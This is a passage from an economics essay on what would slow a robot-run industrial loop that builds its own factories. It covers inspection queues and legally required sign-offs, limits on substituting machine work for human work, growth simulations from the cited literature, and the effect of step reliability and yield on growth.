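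Binder gives Tesla's Shanghai factory as an example of current best practice and says it was built in 168 days. That figure seems to cover only the time between Tesla's application for the power supply and the first transmission of electricity, which Monika (2019), in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt*, puts at 168 *working* days, citing the state news agency Xinhua. The confusion may come from press coverage such as Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019), where the text above the article announces a plant finished in 168 working days, but the article itself describes the time from permits to the electricity hookup.

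Tesla broke ground on its car factory in China at the start of 2019 and was assembling more than 1,000 cars a week by December 30, according to Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020). That was about a third of the rate planned for the first phase. Tesla's later battery factory in Shanghai took seven months from the start of construction to its official completion in December 2024, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla expands into China's grid market* (2025). The first battery unit came off the line 47 days after completion.

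The correction makes little difference to Binder's result because his summary estimate of 0.59, which also includes higher mining costs, already uses a six-month lag for structures, corresponding to a year of construction. However, it would be a mistake to assume that industry has already gone from bare ground to full production in six months. Binder's hope that robot crews working day and night could finish structures in three to six months may still be realistic. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that Colossus, a large AI data center, took 122 days, although one to two years is more typical.

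Epoch AI also points out that companies build very large data centers in phases, which lets some of the work overlap. Phasing reduces the waiting even if the crew works no faster. Suppose a crew takes a year to build a factory with four sections. If the factory opens only when all four are done, the average piece of capital waits about six months. If the crew finishes one section every three months and opens it immediately, the average wait falls to about six weeks, although the inspector has to come four times instead of once.

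### When a delay becomes a queue

The delays described so far don't depend on how many factories the loop builds. Concrete takes as long to harden in the thousandth factory as in the first, and a legal notice period doesn't lengthen when more people file notices. The wait for an inspector does depend on the number of factories, because more factories keep the inspector busier.

In the simplest model of a queue, with jobs that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait before an inspection starts is

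λ/(μ(μ − λ)),

where λ is the number of jobs that arrive per month and μ is the number that an inspector can complete. An inspector who can complete ten jobs a month and receives five keeps each waiting for three days on average. With nine jobs a month the average wait is 27 days, and with 9.9 it would eventually reach almost ten months. The wait becomes long well before the inspector runs out of hours, so a loop that wants to grow quickly should employ more inspectors than it strictly needs and accept that they will sometimes have nothing to do.

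Once jobs arrive faster than inspectors can complete them, the queue keeps growing. Suppose a country's inspectors can approve 1,200 new production lines a year, and each line in service builds enough equipment for the loop to double annually. The loop reaches the inspectors' limit when it has about 1,730 lines. After that, only 1,200 lines can open each year, however many are finished. The next doubling takes 1.4 years, the one after it 2.9 years and the third 5.8 years. If the lines in service keep building at the same rate, a line finished one year after the loop reaches the limit waits four months for approval, and a line finished two years after waits 17 months.

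Growth therefore changes from exponential to linear, although output has no ceiling as long as each line needs approval only once and never wears out. The delay now comes from a shortage of inspection hours and, as with the labor ceiling, twice as many inspectors would postpone the limit by only one doubling time. Adding a few inspectors is a simple way to distinguish this shortage from a fixed delay, because the wait gets shorter only if the loop is short of inspection hours.

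### Sign-off required by law

Better technology can remove the need for a person where machines cannot yet judge the work, but not where a law, an insurer or a customer requires one. Such a requirement can remain even after machines become better inspectors than people. A legislature could also repeal a legal requirement without any technical progress, so it is hard to forecast from trends in robotics how long legal sign-off will be required.

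A building inspection may take only a few hours of work, but waiting for it can delay a whole project. Most American states base their rules on the International Building Code, a model text that states and cities adopt with changes. Under the code, builders must leave work such as foundations and framing exposed until an inspector has approved it, so a crew that is ready to pour concrete over steel bars has to wait until the bars have been inspected. No one may occupy a new building until a local official issues a certificate of occupancy.

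The European Union's Pressure Equipment Directive of 2014, which covers boilers, tanks and industrial piping, sets the approval procedure according to the hazard. Manufacturers assess the least dangerous equipment themselves. For the most dangerous, an outside body must take part, but the manufacturer can choose how. The body may approve the design and then either test every unit or audit the factory's quality system. With audits, inspection hours depend mostly on the number of factories and designs, so a loop could make many more boilers with the same number of inspectors.

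The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, lets manufacturers certify most machines themselves. It requires an outside assessment for a short list of products, including safety components whose behavior keeps changing through machine learning. A robot that keeps learning to avoid collisions could therefore need outside approval, unlike a conventional conveyor belt.

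### Ways to shorten the wait

Approving a design once, known as type approval, is the most effective change for a loop that makes many identical machines. Each new version of the design may need a fresh approval, but the factory can keep making the old version in the meantime, so the wait delays the improvement without leaving any machines idle. This delay would affect a loop that depends on frequent redesign to reduce its repair hours more than one that only makes copies.

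Self-certification removes the wait for an outsider but still makes someone responsible for the work. In England, for example, electricians who belong to an approved scheme can certify their own work in homes instead of waiting for a building inspector. They still have to spend time testing the wiring, but they are already on site.

Remote inspection saves travel and lets inspectors share their work. If ten towns each have one inspector who can complete ten jobs a month and receives nine, the average job waits 27 days. If the ten inspectors worked by camera and took jobs from all the towns in order of arrival, the wait would fall to about two days, with no change in the number of inspectors or the time each job takes. This works only for things a camera or sensor can show. A weld with a hidden crack may need an ultrasonic test, which a person or machine on site has to carry out.

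A company can also build somewhere else. Binder expects regulation to slow the deployment of robots but not stop it, because if one American state regulates them away, companies will build the factories in a neighboring state, and a country that refuses robots will fall behind one that accepts them. This argument is fairly strong for rules about factories, which apply where the factory stands, but weaker for rules about products. A boiler for sale in the EU must meet EU requirements wherever it is made, so moving the factory does not avoid the inspection unless the loop's boilers also stay outside the EU. Moving may also mean waiting for new power lines, roads and suppliers.

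A jurisdiction can also approve projects quickly without being lax. When Tesla planned its Shanghai battery factory, the Lin-gang district offered what it called a project service package. Min Zhiguang, a local approvals official, told China Daily that the package gives companies an overview of the requirements they must meet and the services the government can provide. Tesla began using it in December 2023, about five months before construction started, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024). The factory still needed a construction permit. The district seems to have saved time by coordinating its departments and starting early, and other places could do the same without dropping any inspections.

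### The case for keeping human approval

An outside check is needed mainly because a manufacturer gains from opening early, while other people bear much of the harm if something fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing underestimated the danger of a flight-control system that could push the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. This example supports independent checks, but it doesn't show that humans must do them, since Boeing's employees were human. An inspection system from a different supplier might also provide that independence.

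The argument for using a person rests more on responsibility and on people making different errors from AI models. A court can hold an engineer to account for a false signature, and an engineer who fears losing a license has a reason to refuse to give one. If the same AI model designed and inspected a factory, it could easily miss its own design mistakes. A person would miss things too, but probably not exactly the same ones.

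Rapid growth makes hidden faults more serious. If a fault appears only after six months of use, the number of affected machines will by then have grown by a factor of 1.4 in a loop that doubles every year, and by a factor of nearly five in one that doubles every 80 days. A pause before each new design goes into mass production gives faults time to appear in a small number of machines.

If robot-run industry doubles every year, these precautions slow its growth only slightly. A one-month wait for every new machine lengthens the doubling time by about three weeks, and a wait that applies only to new designs lengthens it less. The waits matter more if machines become much faster or if the government hires too few inspectors. An inspector who must clear ten times as many factories in the same working week may also start signing without looking, in which case factories still wait for a signature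 that provides little protection.

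## Complementarity: how far plentiful machine work can offset scarce human work

A factory short of mechanics can save some human work by using more machine work, which the labor ceiling of 1/s doesn't account for. It can keep spare robots and leave broken ones unrepaired, or fit extra sensors so that an inspector needs to look less often. If machine work is plentiful enough, a loop could get far more than 1/s times its original output from the same people, though each further saving is likely to take more machine work than the last.

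How far machine work can offset scarce human work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If human work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machine work, a factory raises its ratio of machine work to human work by about σ percent. If σ is 0, the ratio never changes and the ceiling stays at 1/s. If σ is 0.5 and a mechanic's hour becomes four times as expensive relative to machine work, the factory uses twice as much machine work for each hour the mechanic works.

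### The ceiling when machines can partly make up for people

Economists usually model this with a constant-elasticity production function. Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks, and y is the amount of work that goes into each. Output is

Y = [average of y^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output falls to zero when any noticeable share of the tasks gets no work. A *weak link* is a task whose scarcity limits total output however plentiful the other tasks become.

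Now let people do a share s of the tasks and machines do the rest. L workers, spread evenly over the manual tasks, supply L/s to each. Machines that do the work of X people supply X/(1 − s) to each automated task. Then

Y = [(1 − s)·(X/(1 − s))^((σ−1)/σ) + s·(L/s)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the machines' term shrinks toward zero as X grows. Only the human term remains, and output approaches

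Y_max = L · s^(−1/(1−σ)).

This is the ceiling from Tadepalli's model of AI research, with s in place of 1 − α. Without machines the same workers would produce L, so output can grow by at most a factor of s^(−1/(1−σ)). The table shows how much this factor depends on σ. Its last column gives the time a loop with a manual share of 5 percent would take to reach the ceiling if it doubled every year until then.

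| σ | Ceiling with 20% of tasks manual | With 5% manual | With 1% manual | Years of annual doubling (5% manual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 42 | 316 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 72 | 720 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 8.6 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 1,789 | 100,000 | 10.8 |

Two people who agree that 5 percent of tasks will stay manual can therefore disagree about whether output can grow 20-fold or 1,800-fold. An economist who shows that σ is below 1 has shown that a ceiling exists, but very little about how near it is. The ceiling may not matter at the upper end of the table, since a loop with room to grow 400-fold would probably run short of energy or land first. Near σ = 0, the loop would run short of people well before it reached other limits.

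The multiple is the product of two factors. People moving into the manual tasks contribute 1/s, and the extra machine work around them contributes s^(−σ/(1−σ)). When the manual share s is 5 percent and σ is 0.5, each factor is 20.

Leaving out the first factor makes automation look much less valuable. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use only the second factor to estimate how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. For software, which is about 2 percent of the US economy, the gain is 2 percent of GDP with σ at 0.5. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, it is about 18 percent with σ at 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar figure from a later essay by Charles Jones, in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 percent.

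The second factor gives that 19 percent when σ is 0.2. If all the freed inputs could move to the remaining tasks, GDP would rise to 2.4 times its old level. Not all of them could, since some office workers will never learn to repair boilers. But it is rather pessimistic to assume that half the economy's inputs would sit idle over the decade or two that Conversable Economist discusses.

### Slowing down before the ceiling

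With fixed proportions, a loop grows at full speed and then stops. With σ above 0, it starts to slow much earlier because each new machine adds less output than the one before. The table shows a hypothetical loop that would double every year if machines did everything, but in which 5 percent of tasks are manual and σ is 0.5. The loop reinvests all its output, and its machines never wear out. The table starts when output has reached 20 times its original level and everyone works on the manual tasks.

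| Output (original = 1) | Machine work per person, in workers | Years since output was 20 | Years if machines did everything | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 120 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 25% |
| 200 | 361 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 50% |
| 300 | 1,083 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 75% |
| 380 | 6,859 | 32 | 4.2 | 95% |

The loop's output reaches 200, half its ceiling of 400, in about five years, which is not much longer than full automation would take. Reaching 300 takes four more years, and getting close to 400 takes decades. At 200, output is growing at 19 percent a year, compared with 69 percent for a loop with no manual steps. Most of the growth beyond 200 is therefore too slow to be of much practical use for continued doubling.

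The last column assumes that people earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output. At the halfway point, each worker would earn 100 times what a worker produced before automation. In general, people's share of income is (Y/Y_max)^((1−σ)/σ), so this share gives some indication of how close a loop is to running short of labor. If substitution is difficult, this indication comes late. With σ at 0.2, people would receive only 6 percent of income when output was already half the maximum.

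### Baumol's cost disease and the slowest step

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did a century earlier, while factories need ever fewer hours per product. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become steadily more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep going to concerts anyway, a growing share of spending and labor goes to activities whose productivity barely rises, and the growth of the whole economy slows toward the growth rate of those activities. In a robot factory, the mechanics' work is the part whose productivity barely rises, so it slows growth in the same way.

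Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a model where machines gradually take over more tasks. AI could in principle lead to a growth singularity, with output becoming infinite at a finite date. But as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their result, the sectors that are hardest to improve keep growth within bounds. In the model, automation concentrates people on fewer tasks, so each hour of their work goes further, but it also spreads the existing machines over more tasks, leaving fewer for each.

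The ceiling formula shows how fast output can grow if automation never finishes. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining manual tasks every year, s falls at the rate x and the ceiling rises at

x/(1 − σ).

With x at 2 percent, the ceiling rises 2.9 percent a year if σ is 0.3 and 4 percent a year if σ is 0.5. A small amount of substitution therefore makes each newly automated task more valuable, even though it cannot replace automation.

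Benjamin Jones applied a similar argument to research. In his model, steps that are hard to improve limit what AI can add, and the overall gain is a harmonic mean of the gains in the separate steps. Dividing each step's share of the original time by its speedup and adding the results gives the fraction of the original time still needed, and the overall gain is the reciprocal of that fraction. If machines speed up three of four equally long steps 100-fold and leave the fourth unchanged, the ordinary average gain is about 75-fold, but the harmonic mean is only 3.9, because the fourth step still takes a quarter of the original time.

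For an overall gain of G, each step's share of the original time divided by that step's gain must add up, across all steps, to no more than 1/G. A tenfold gain is therefore impossible if any step that took more than a tenth of the time stays at its old speed. This is Amdahl's law extended to many steps with different speedups. It matches the production function with σ at 0 if people can move freely between steps.

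The economist Jakub Growiec has argued that people and machines are complements while a task is only partly automated, and become substitutes once machines can do all of it. A robot that can unbolt a broken gearbox but not fit the new one makes a mechanic more productive, and more of these robots raise the demand for mechanics. Once robots can also fit the new gearbox, they compete with mechanics. Mechanics' pay could therefore rise for years while their job gets easier, and then fall abruptly.

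Growiec's point also limits what past experience can show about full automation. An estimate of how well machines complement people, drawn from an economy with many half-automated tasks, may describe those tasks accurately but be a poor guide to what happens when machines can finish them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, treats complete automation of production as a special case because machines could then replicate themselves.

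### Evidence on the elasticity

Direct estimates of σ between production tasks are scarce. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 based on research into a related quantity, how easily businesses substitute capital for labor. In the work they cite, Sebastian Gechert and colleagues review many estimates and argue for a mean of 0.3, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval report values from 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young reports values of about 0.4 to 0.5.

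Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ. A firm that faces higher wages can use more machines for tasks that are already automated, and it can also automate another task. The measured elasticity between capital and labor includes both responses, while σ includes only the first. Their reading is right for estimates that cover long periods. Over a year or two, a firm may not have time to automate anything new, and the two elasticities would then be much the same.

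If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share of business income would keep rising as it became cheaper. In the US private business sector, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This fits an elasticity below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.2, which gives a 42-fold ceiling, or 0.6, which gives an 1,800-fold one. The evidence also concerns how well computing replaces other inputs in general, and a mechanic's work may be quite different.

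For AI research, Tadepalli uses 0.61. That value may well be reasonable for work on a computer, where a researcher who is short of time can often run more experiments instead of thinking harder about which one to run. There is less reason to expect it to hold for installation or repair.

The elasticity probably varies a lot between the manual steps of a robot factory. A plant with cheap robots can replace a whole arm instead of repairing a joint, so machine production can make up for many hours of repair. Legal sign-offs allow almost no such substitution. If the law requires an inspector's signature on every boiler, a thousand extra sensors do not reduce the number of signatures, although they may shorten the time each one takes. The ceiling for signatures would be close to 1/s even if σ for repair were 0.5.

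All these estimates also come from economies where machine work was far less plentiful than it would be in a mature loop. In the example with σ at 0.5, the loop needs 361 machine workers per person to get halfway to the ceiling, a ratio at which no business has ever operated. The first spare robots save a lot of urgent repair work, but the hundredth may save none, so σ could well fall toward 0 as machines become abundant. The higher ceilings in the table depend on σ staying constant over the whole range.

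### How a high average can hide a bottleneck

The estimated elasticity of substitution between machines and human work can be well above 1 for a whole industry or country even if a few tasks have no substitute. Suppose an industry uses 100 hours of human work per unit of output. Machines can replace 95 of those hours, with an elasticity of 1.5, but can't replace the other 5. An economist who watches how the industry responds to small changes in wages will measure an elasticity of nearly 1.5, because the replaceable hours make up most of the total. Once machines have replaced those 95 hours, every unit still takes 5 hours of human work, so output can grow no more than 20-fold with the same amount of human work, even though an elasticity above 1 implies that output has no ceiling.

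The measured elasticity would fall as the flexible hours disappeared, but by then the loop would already be close to its limit. The estimate would therefore be highest, and so most reassuring, when planners relied on it most.

Changes in what people buy can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose mechanics become scarce and machine tools, which need a lot of repair work, become expensive. Households and firms may spend more on streamed films and software, which need almost none. GDP keeps rising with the same number of mechanics, so the economy as a whole looks flexible. But machine tool production has stopped growing, and a production loop can't use films in place of machine tools to build its next factory. The loop's growth depends on how easily it can substitute among its own inputs, which may be much harder than substitution in the whole economy.

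Measuring at the level of the plant avoids only some of this, because a car plant that buys ready-made motors has no record of the hours the supplier's mechanics spent. It can also lead to the opposite error, since a plant with a fixed layout may seem unable to save any repair work even though its owner could replace it with one that needs half as much.

### Jones and Tonetti's two simulations

Jones and Tonetti, in the March 2026 version of their paper, make the most detailed attempt to turn weak links into a forecast. In their model, the economy divides its output among consumption, research and investment in machines. Research produces ideas, ideas make machines more productive, and a machine takes over a task when it becomes cheaper than a person. Automation makes research cheaper, which leads to more ideas and more automation. Ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. The model uses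 a σ of 0.3.

They run two simulations, both of which assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, where they estimate that machines' productivity has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the second, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

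| | AI continues the past | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Manual tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after many decades | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
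| If 3% of tasks stay manual forever | Growth eventually falls toward 0.5% | Growth eventually falls toward 0.5% |

If AI continues past trends, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than under constant growth. The paths with and without a permanent 3 percent of manual tasks look the same for the next 75 years. The last weak links determine the eventual outcome, but the pace of growth until then depends on how quickly machines take over the others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) makes a similar argument in words, that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

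Whether growth explodes depends on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth makes the next one faster. They give an approximation in which g is the initial growth rate of total output, about 3 percent:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ))/g.

The full model gives 0.95 for the first simulation and 2.06 for the second. Even the first economy would eventually grow at 19 percent a year if the share of manual tasks kept shrinking toward zero, but it would approach that rate extremely slowly.

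The first simulation is close enough to the threshold that the choice of σ matters a great deal. With everything else in the approximation held fixed, Φ is about 0.9 when σ is 0.2 and 1.3 when σ is 0.5. The evidence only places σ roughly within that range, so growth in an economy with the same history of automation could either settle at a steady rate or explode.

The results have also changed between versions. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19 percent and warned that the draft's weak link was its use of ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks had been automated. In slides from May, Jones shows growth reaching 13 percent in the faster scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical discussion of a later version, gives 2040 as the date for that rate and 0.2 as the value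 of σ. These revisions are moderate, and growth speeds up gradually in every version. The ChatGPT estimates are a more serious weakness. In the March version, halving the estimated pace of past automation reduces the calculated gap between machines and people in American business from 3.6 points to 0.1.

### Why other simulations grow much faster

An online essay, *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, reaches a very different result using a model with the same long-run logic. It modifies a growth model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, in which the largest AI training run so far determines how many tasks AI can do. The essay caps the share of tasks that AI can ever take over and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

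| Share of tasks always left to people | Double-digit growth starts | Double-digit growth ends | Peak growth of world output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2037 | Never | 85% |
| 1% | 2037 | 2100 | 81% |
| 5% | 2037 | 2084 | 71% |
| 10% | 2038 | 2072 | 60% |
| 20% | 2038 | 2052 | 44% |
| 40% | 2038 | 2048 | 23% |
| 60% | 2044 | 2049 | 12% |
| 80% | Never | – | 6% |

The slowest task still determines growth in the end, as in Jones and Tonetti. Before that, an economy with 5 percent of its tasks left to people grows at 10 percent or more for 47 years.

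Part of the disagreement is about what a share of tasks means. Jones and Tonetti count all the tasks that production has needed since the middle of the 20th century, and estimate that machines did 81 percent of them in 2023, leaving 19 percent to people. The 3 percent that stay manual forever in their pessimistic case are about a sixth of the tasks people do now. Davidson's model starts from the tasks people do now, so the comparable row in the table is closer to 20 percent than to 3 percent. Growth in that row still peaks at 44 percent a year.

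Most of the gap comes from the speed of automation. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining manual tasks each year, the manual share in Jones and Tonetti's count takes 79 years to fall from 19 percent to 5, compared with 33 years at 4 percent a year. Their simulations are somewhat faster because automation accelerates, but still take decades. In Davidson's model, larger training runs automate most tasks within several years. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, a fall from 19 to 5 percent raises the ceiling on output 6.7-fold. Spread over 79 years, that is growth of 2.4 percent a year. If the same fall took five years and there were enough machines, growth would be 38 percent a year, with the same tasks left to people and the same elasticity.

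The essay also models slower automation, in which machines eventually take over every task, but some tasks need far more computing power than others. When half of all tasks needed up to a billion times more training compute, full automation came 41 years after the start of double-digit growth instead of five, and peak growth fell from 109 percent to 37 percent.

The essay's simulated economy grows by at least 10 percent a year for 47 years, which multiplies output at least 88-fold. If 5 percent of tasks remain manual and the workforce stays constant, output can rise at most 20-fold when inputs are used in fixed proportions (σ = 0), and this limit reaches 88-fold only at about σ = 0.33. The economy therefore needs an elasticity at least that high, workers who become considerably more productive at the manual tasks, or more workers.

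How soon weak links limit growth also depends on how much the economy saves. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output and starts with capital worth two and a half years of output. After wear and tear, its capital grows by 3 percent a year. If it invested everything, capital would grow by 35 percent a year with the same technology. Their slow growth paths are therefore a forecast for a society that consumes most of what it makes, and a robot-run loop that reinvests nearly everything would run into its weak links much sooner.

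Both assumptions about the speed of automation are open to doubt. Jones and Tonetti's faster case applies one unusual industry's record to everything from kitchens to building sites, and their slower case assumes that AI changes nothing fundamental. Davidson's model makes automation depend on training compute. That is a natural assumption for programming but much weaker for manual work, because AI may be able to work out exactly how to replace a pump when no robot can reach it.

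Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to robotics. He expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He thinks Jones's slow calibration implies that such robots will arrive in the 2040s or later. In his view, the elasticity σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. He is right that it would stop mattering for human labor, since there would be no tasks that people must do. But σ would still determine how far machines could make up for a shortage of something else, and he expects other limits, such as energy, to replace labor as the constraint.

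### Automation that keeps pace with growth

Growth can be explosive even with a ceiling on output if the ceiling keeps rising. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result, provided that task automation advances fast enough.

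This follows from the formula for the ceiling, which rises at the steady rate x/(1 − σ) when x is constant. If faster growth also speeds up automation, x rises, and so does the growth rate that the remaining manual tasks allow. Growth would then accelerate even if people still did some of the tasks at every date and σ were well below 1. A low elasticity only means that automation must be faster for this to happen.

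Tadepalli obtains a similar condition for AI research with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computers. In his model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each computer improve quickly enough. This happens in 49 percent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data. In 80 percent of the simulations, the efficiency of the computers is a tighter limit than the human share of the work.

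That is encouraging for research, but it applies poorly to repair and installation. Tadepalli's estimate of how fast AI takes over tasks relies on tests of software and research work. In those tests, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four to seven months, but there is no comparable data for work like fitting a gearbox. A computer can also start new research as soon as the previous result is in, while factory work has to wait for concrete and deliveries.

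Firms might direct their investment at the weak links. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) analyzes one case in which capital similarly flows toward tasks with little data. But for a loop to keep doubling every year once everyone is busy, the share of tasks that people must do has to halve every 1.4 years if σ is 0.3, or every two years if σ is 0.5. At the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business as a whole, that share halves every 41 years, and at the computer industry's pace it halves every 17.

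## O-ring production: when one bad step spoils the product

The limits from scarce hours, waiting time and weak substitution all rest on the assumption that people and robots do each step well. Robots might instead do every step on time and in any quantity, but do some steps badly. A factory would then finish plenty of machines, but too few of them would work.

### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets, malfunctioned in the cold. Expected output with n tasks and k units of capital is

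E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B.

Here B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes, and α measures how strongly extra capital raises output. The quality of task i, qᵢ, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after someone has done the task. A q of 0.95 could mean that one product in 20 is worthless or that every product loses 5 percent of its value. Economists call this *O-ring production* because the qualities multiply.

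If quality halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75 percent. The benefit of doing any other task better also falls by 75 percent, since the improvement goes into products that will probably fail anyway. The same reasoning applies when quality rises. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor argued that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

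In a weak-link model such as Jones and Tonetti's, a task limits output because too little of it gets done. In Kremer's model, enough of every task gets done, but some of it is done badly, and adding more bad work to the same product doesn't help, just as two mediocre welders can't replace a good one. But a firm can copy the whole process as often as it likes. If only 40 percent of the robots a factory makes work, two and a half such factories produce as many working robots as one perfect factory. Poor quality therefore doesn't cap output, but it makes every working machine more expensive, which slows a production loop.

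### Yield and growth

The *yield* is the share of finished units that work. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the unit, the yield is qⁿ. With a hundred steps, the yield is 37 percent if each step is 99 percent reliable and 90 percent if each is 99.9 percent reliable.

Suppose a loop would grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if all its new machines worked and none wore out, but wear removes machines at a rate of 0.1 a year. Its net growth rate is then 0.8 times the yield (the share of new machines that work), minus 0.1.

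| Reliability of each of 100 steps | Yield | Net growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.62 | 1.1 years |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| 99% | 37% | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| 98% | 13% | 0.006 | Over a century |

Below about 97.9 percent reliability, the loop shrinks. Losses from unreliability begin on the first day, whereas a shortage of workers has no effect until the loop reaches the labor ceiling. A loop that achieves 99.9 percent reliability by keeping people on 5 percent of the work grows 20-fold in 4.8 years and then runs short of workers. A fully automated loop with 99 percent reliability has no labor ceiling, but it takes more than 15 years to grow as much. An owner who wanted to grow quickly would therefore keep the people until the robots improved.

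The number of steps is partly a matter of definition. Kremer notes that a waiter's whole job, counted as one task, might have a quality of 0.97, while ordering, serving and payment, counted separately, would each have a quality of about 0.99. Comparing the reliability of a step between factories therefore means little. The average number of fatal defects per unit is a better measure, because the yield is roughly e raised to minus that number. Halving the number of steps reduces defects as much as halving the error rate per step. In Kremer's model, producers with less reliable workers choose simpler products, and a loop with clumsy robots could also choose simpler products.

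The table counts only defects in finished machines. If half of gross output goes into materials and energy, and every industry has the same yield, a yield of 90 percent reduces net growth to 0.55, and the loop shrinks if the yield is below about 56 percent. Melting down the scrap would recover some of this loss.

Machines that make machines can also pass on their faults, as when a worn lathe cuts inaccurate parts for the next lathe. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyzes a similar problem in chains of AI agents, where each stage can inherit an error or add one. If a stage adds an error with probability g, and a check removes a share ρ of inherited errors, the share of bad output settles at

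g/(g + ρ − gρ).

If g is 1 percent for lathes, a check that catches 90 percent of inherited faults keeps the share of bad lathes at 1.1 percent, and one that catches half keeps it at 2 percent. Without any check, every lathe is eventually bad. Even rather careless inspection of production machines therefore prevents most of the harm. A perfect check on inherited faults would still leave the 1 percent of lathes with new faults.

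### Inspection and repair on a motor line

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe what a person still does beside a robot on a working production line. Their company, Neuromeka, had a robot insert and solder three cables on each electric motor at its factory in Pohang, South Korea, a job people had done by hand. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, and 322 of the 324 cable operations succeeded.

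In both failures, the robot's software registered a cable as fully inserted too early, and the cable later came loose. The operator found both faults during routine inspection and fixed each in about 47 seconds, so no motor was lost. At this failure rate, a product with a hundred such operations and no inspection would have a yield of 54 percent. But two failures are too few to measure reliability well, so the yield could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 93 percent.

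Inspection takes far more human time than repair. Before automation, the operator spent about 84 seconds checking each motor, and during the trial, repairs averaged less than one second per motor. If inspection still takes that long, a robot that never failed would save the operator almost no time until the factory trusted it enough to inspect only a sample of motors. The operator also loads parts every 12 to 15 minutes and restarts the machines when something goes wrong. The operator can do all this while the robot solders, which is why Kim and colleagues estimate that automation raises output at this stage by 81 to 99 percent.

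Kremer's variant for production in stages suggests that a loop should put its most reliable workers near the end. If workers can spot a mistake between stages and discard the item, a late mistake wastes more than an early one. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. Likewise, a loop with a few very careful people and many less reliable robots gains most from having the people do final assembly, testing and the first start of a new line.

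### Testing, rework and redundancy

Suppose a test after every step catches 90 percent of mistakes, and someone corrects them. Steps that are 99 percent reliable become 99.9 percent reliable in effect, and net growth in the example rises from 0.19 to 0.62.

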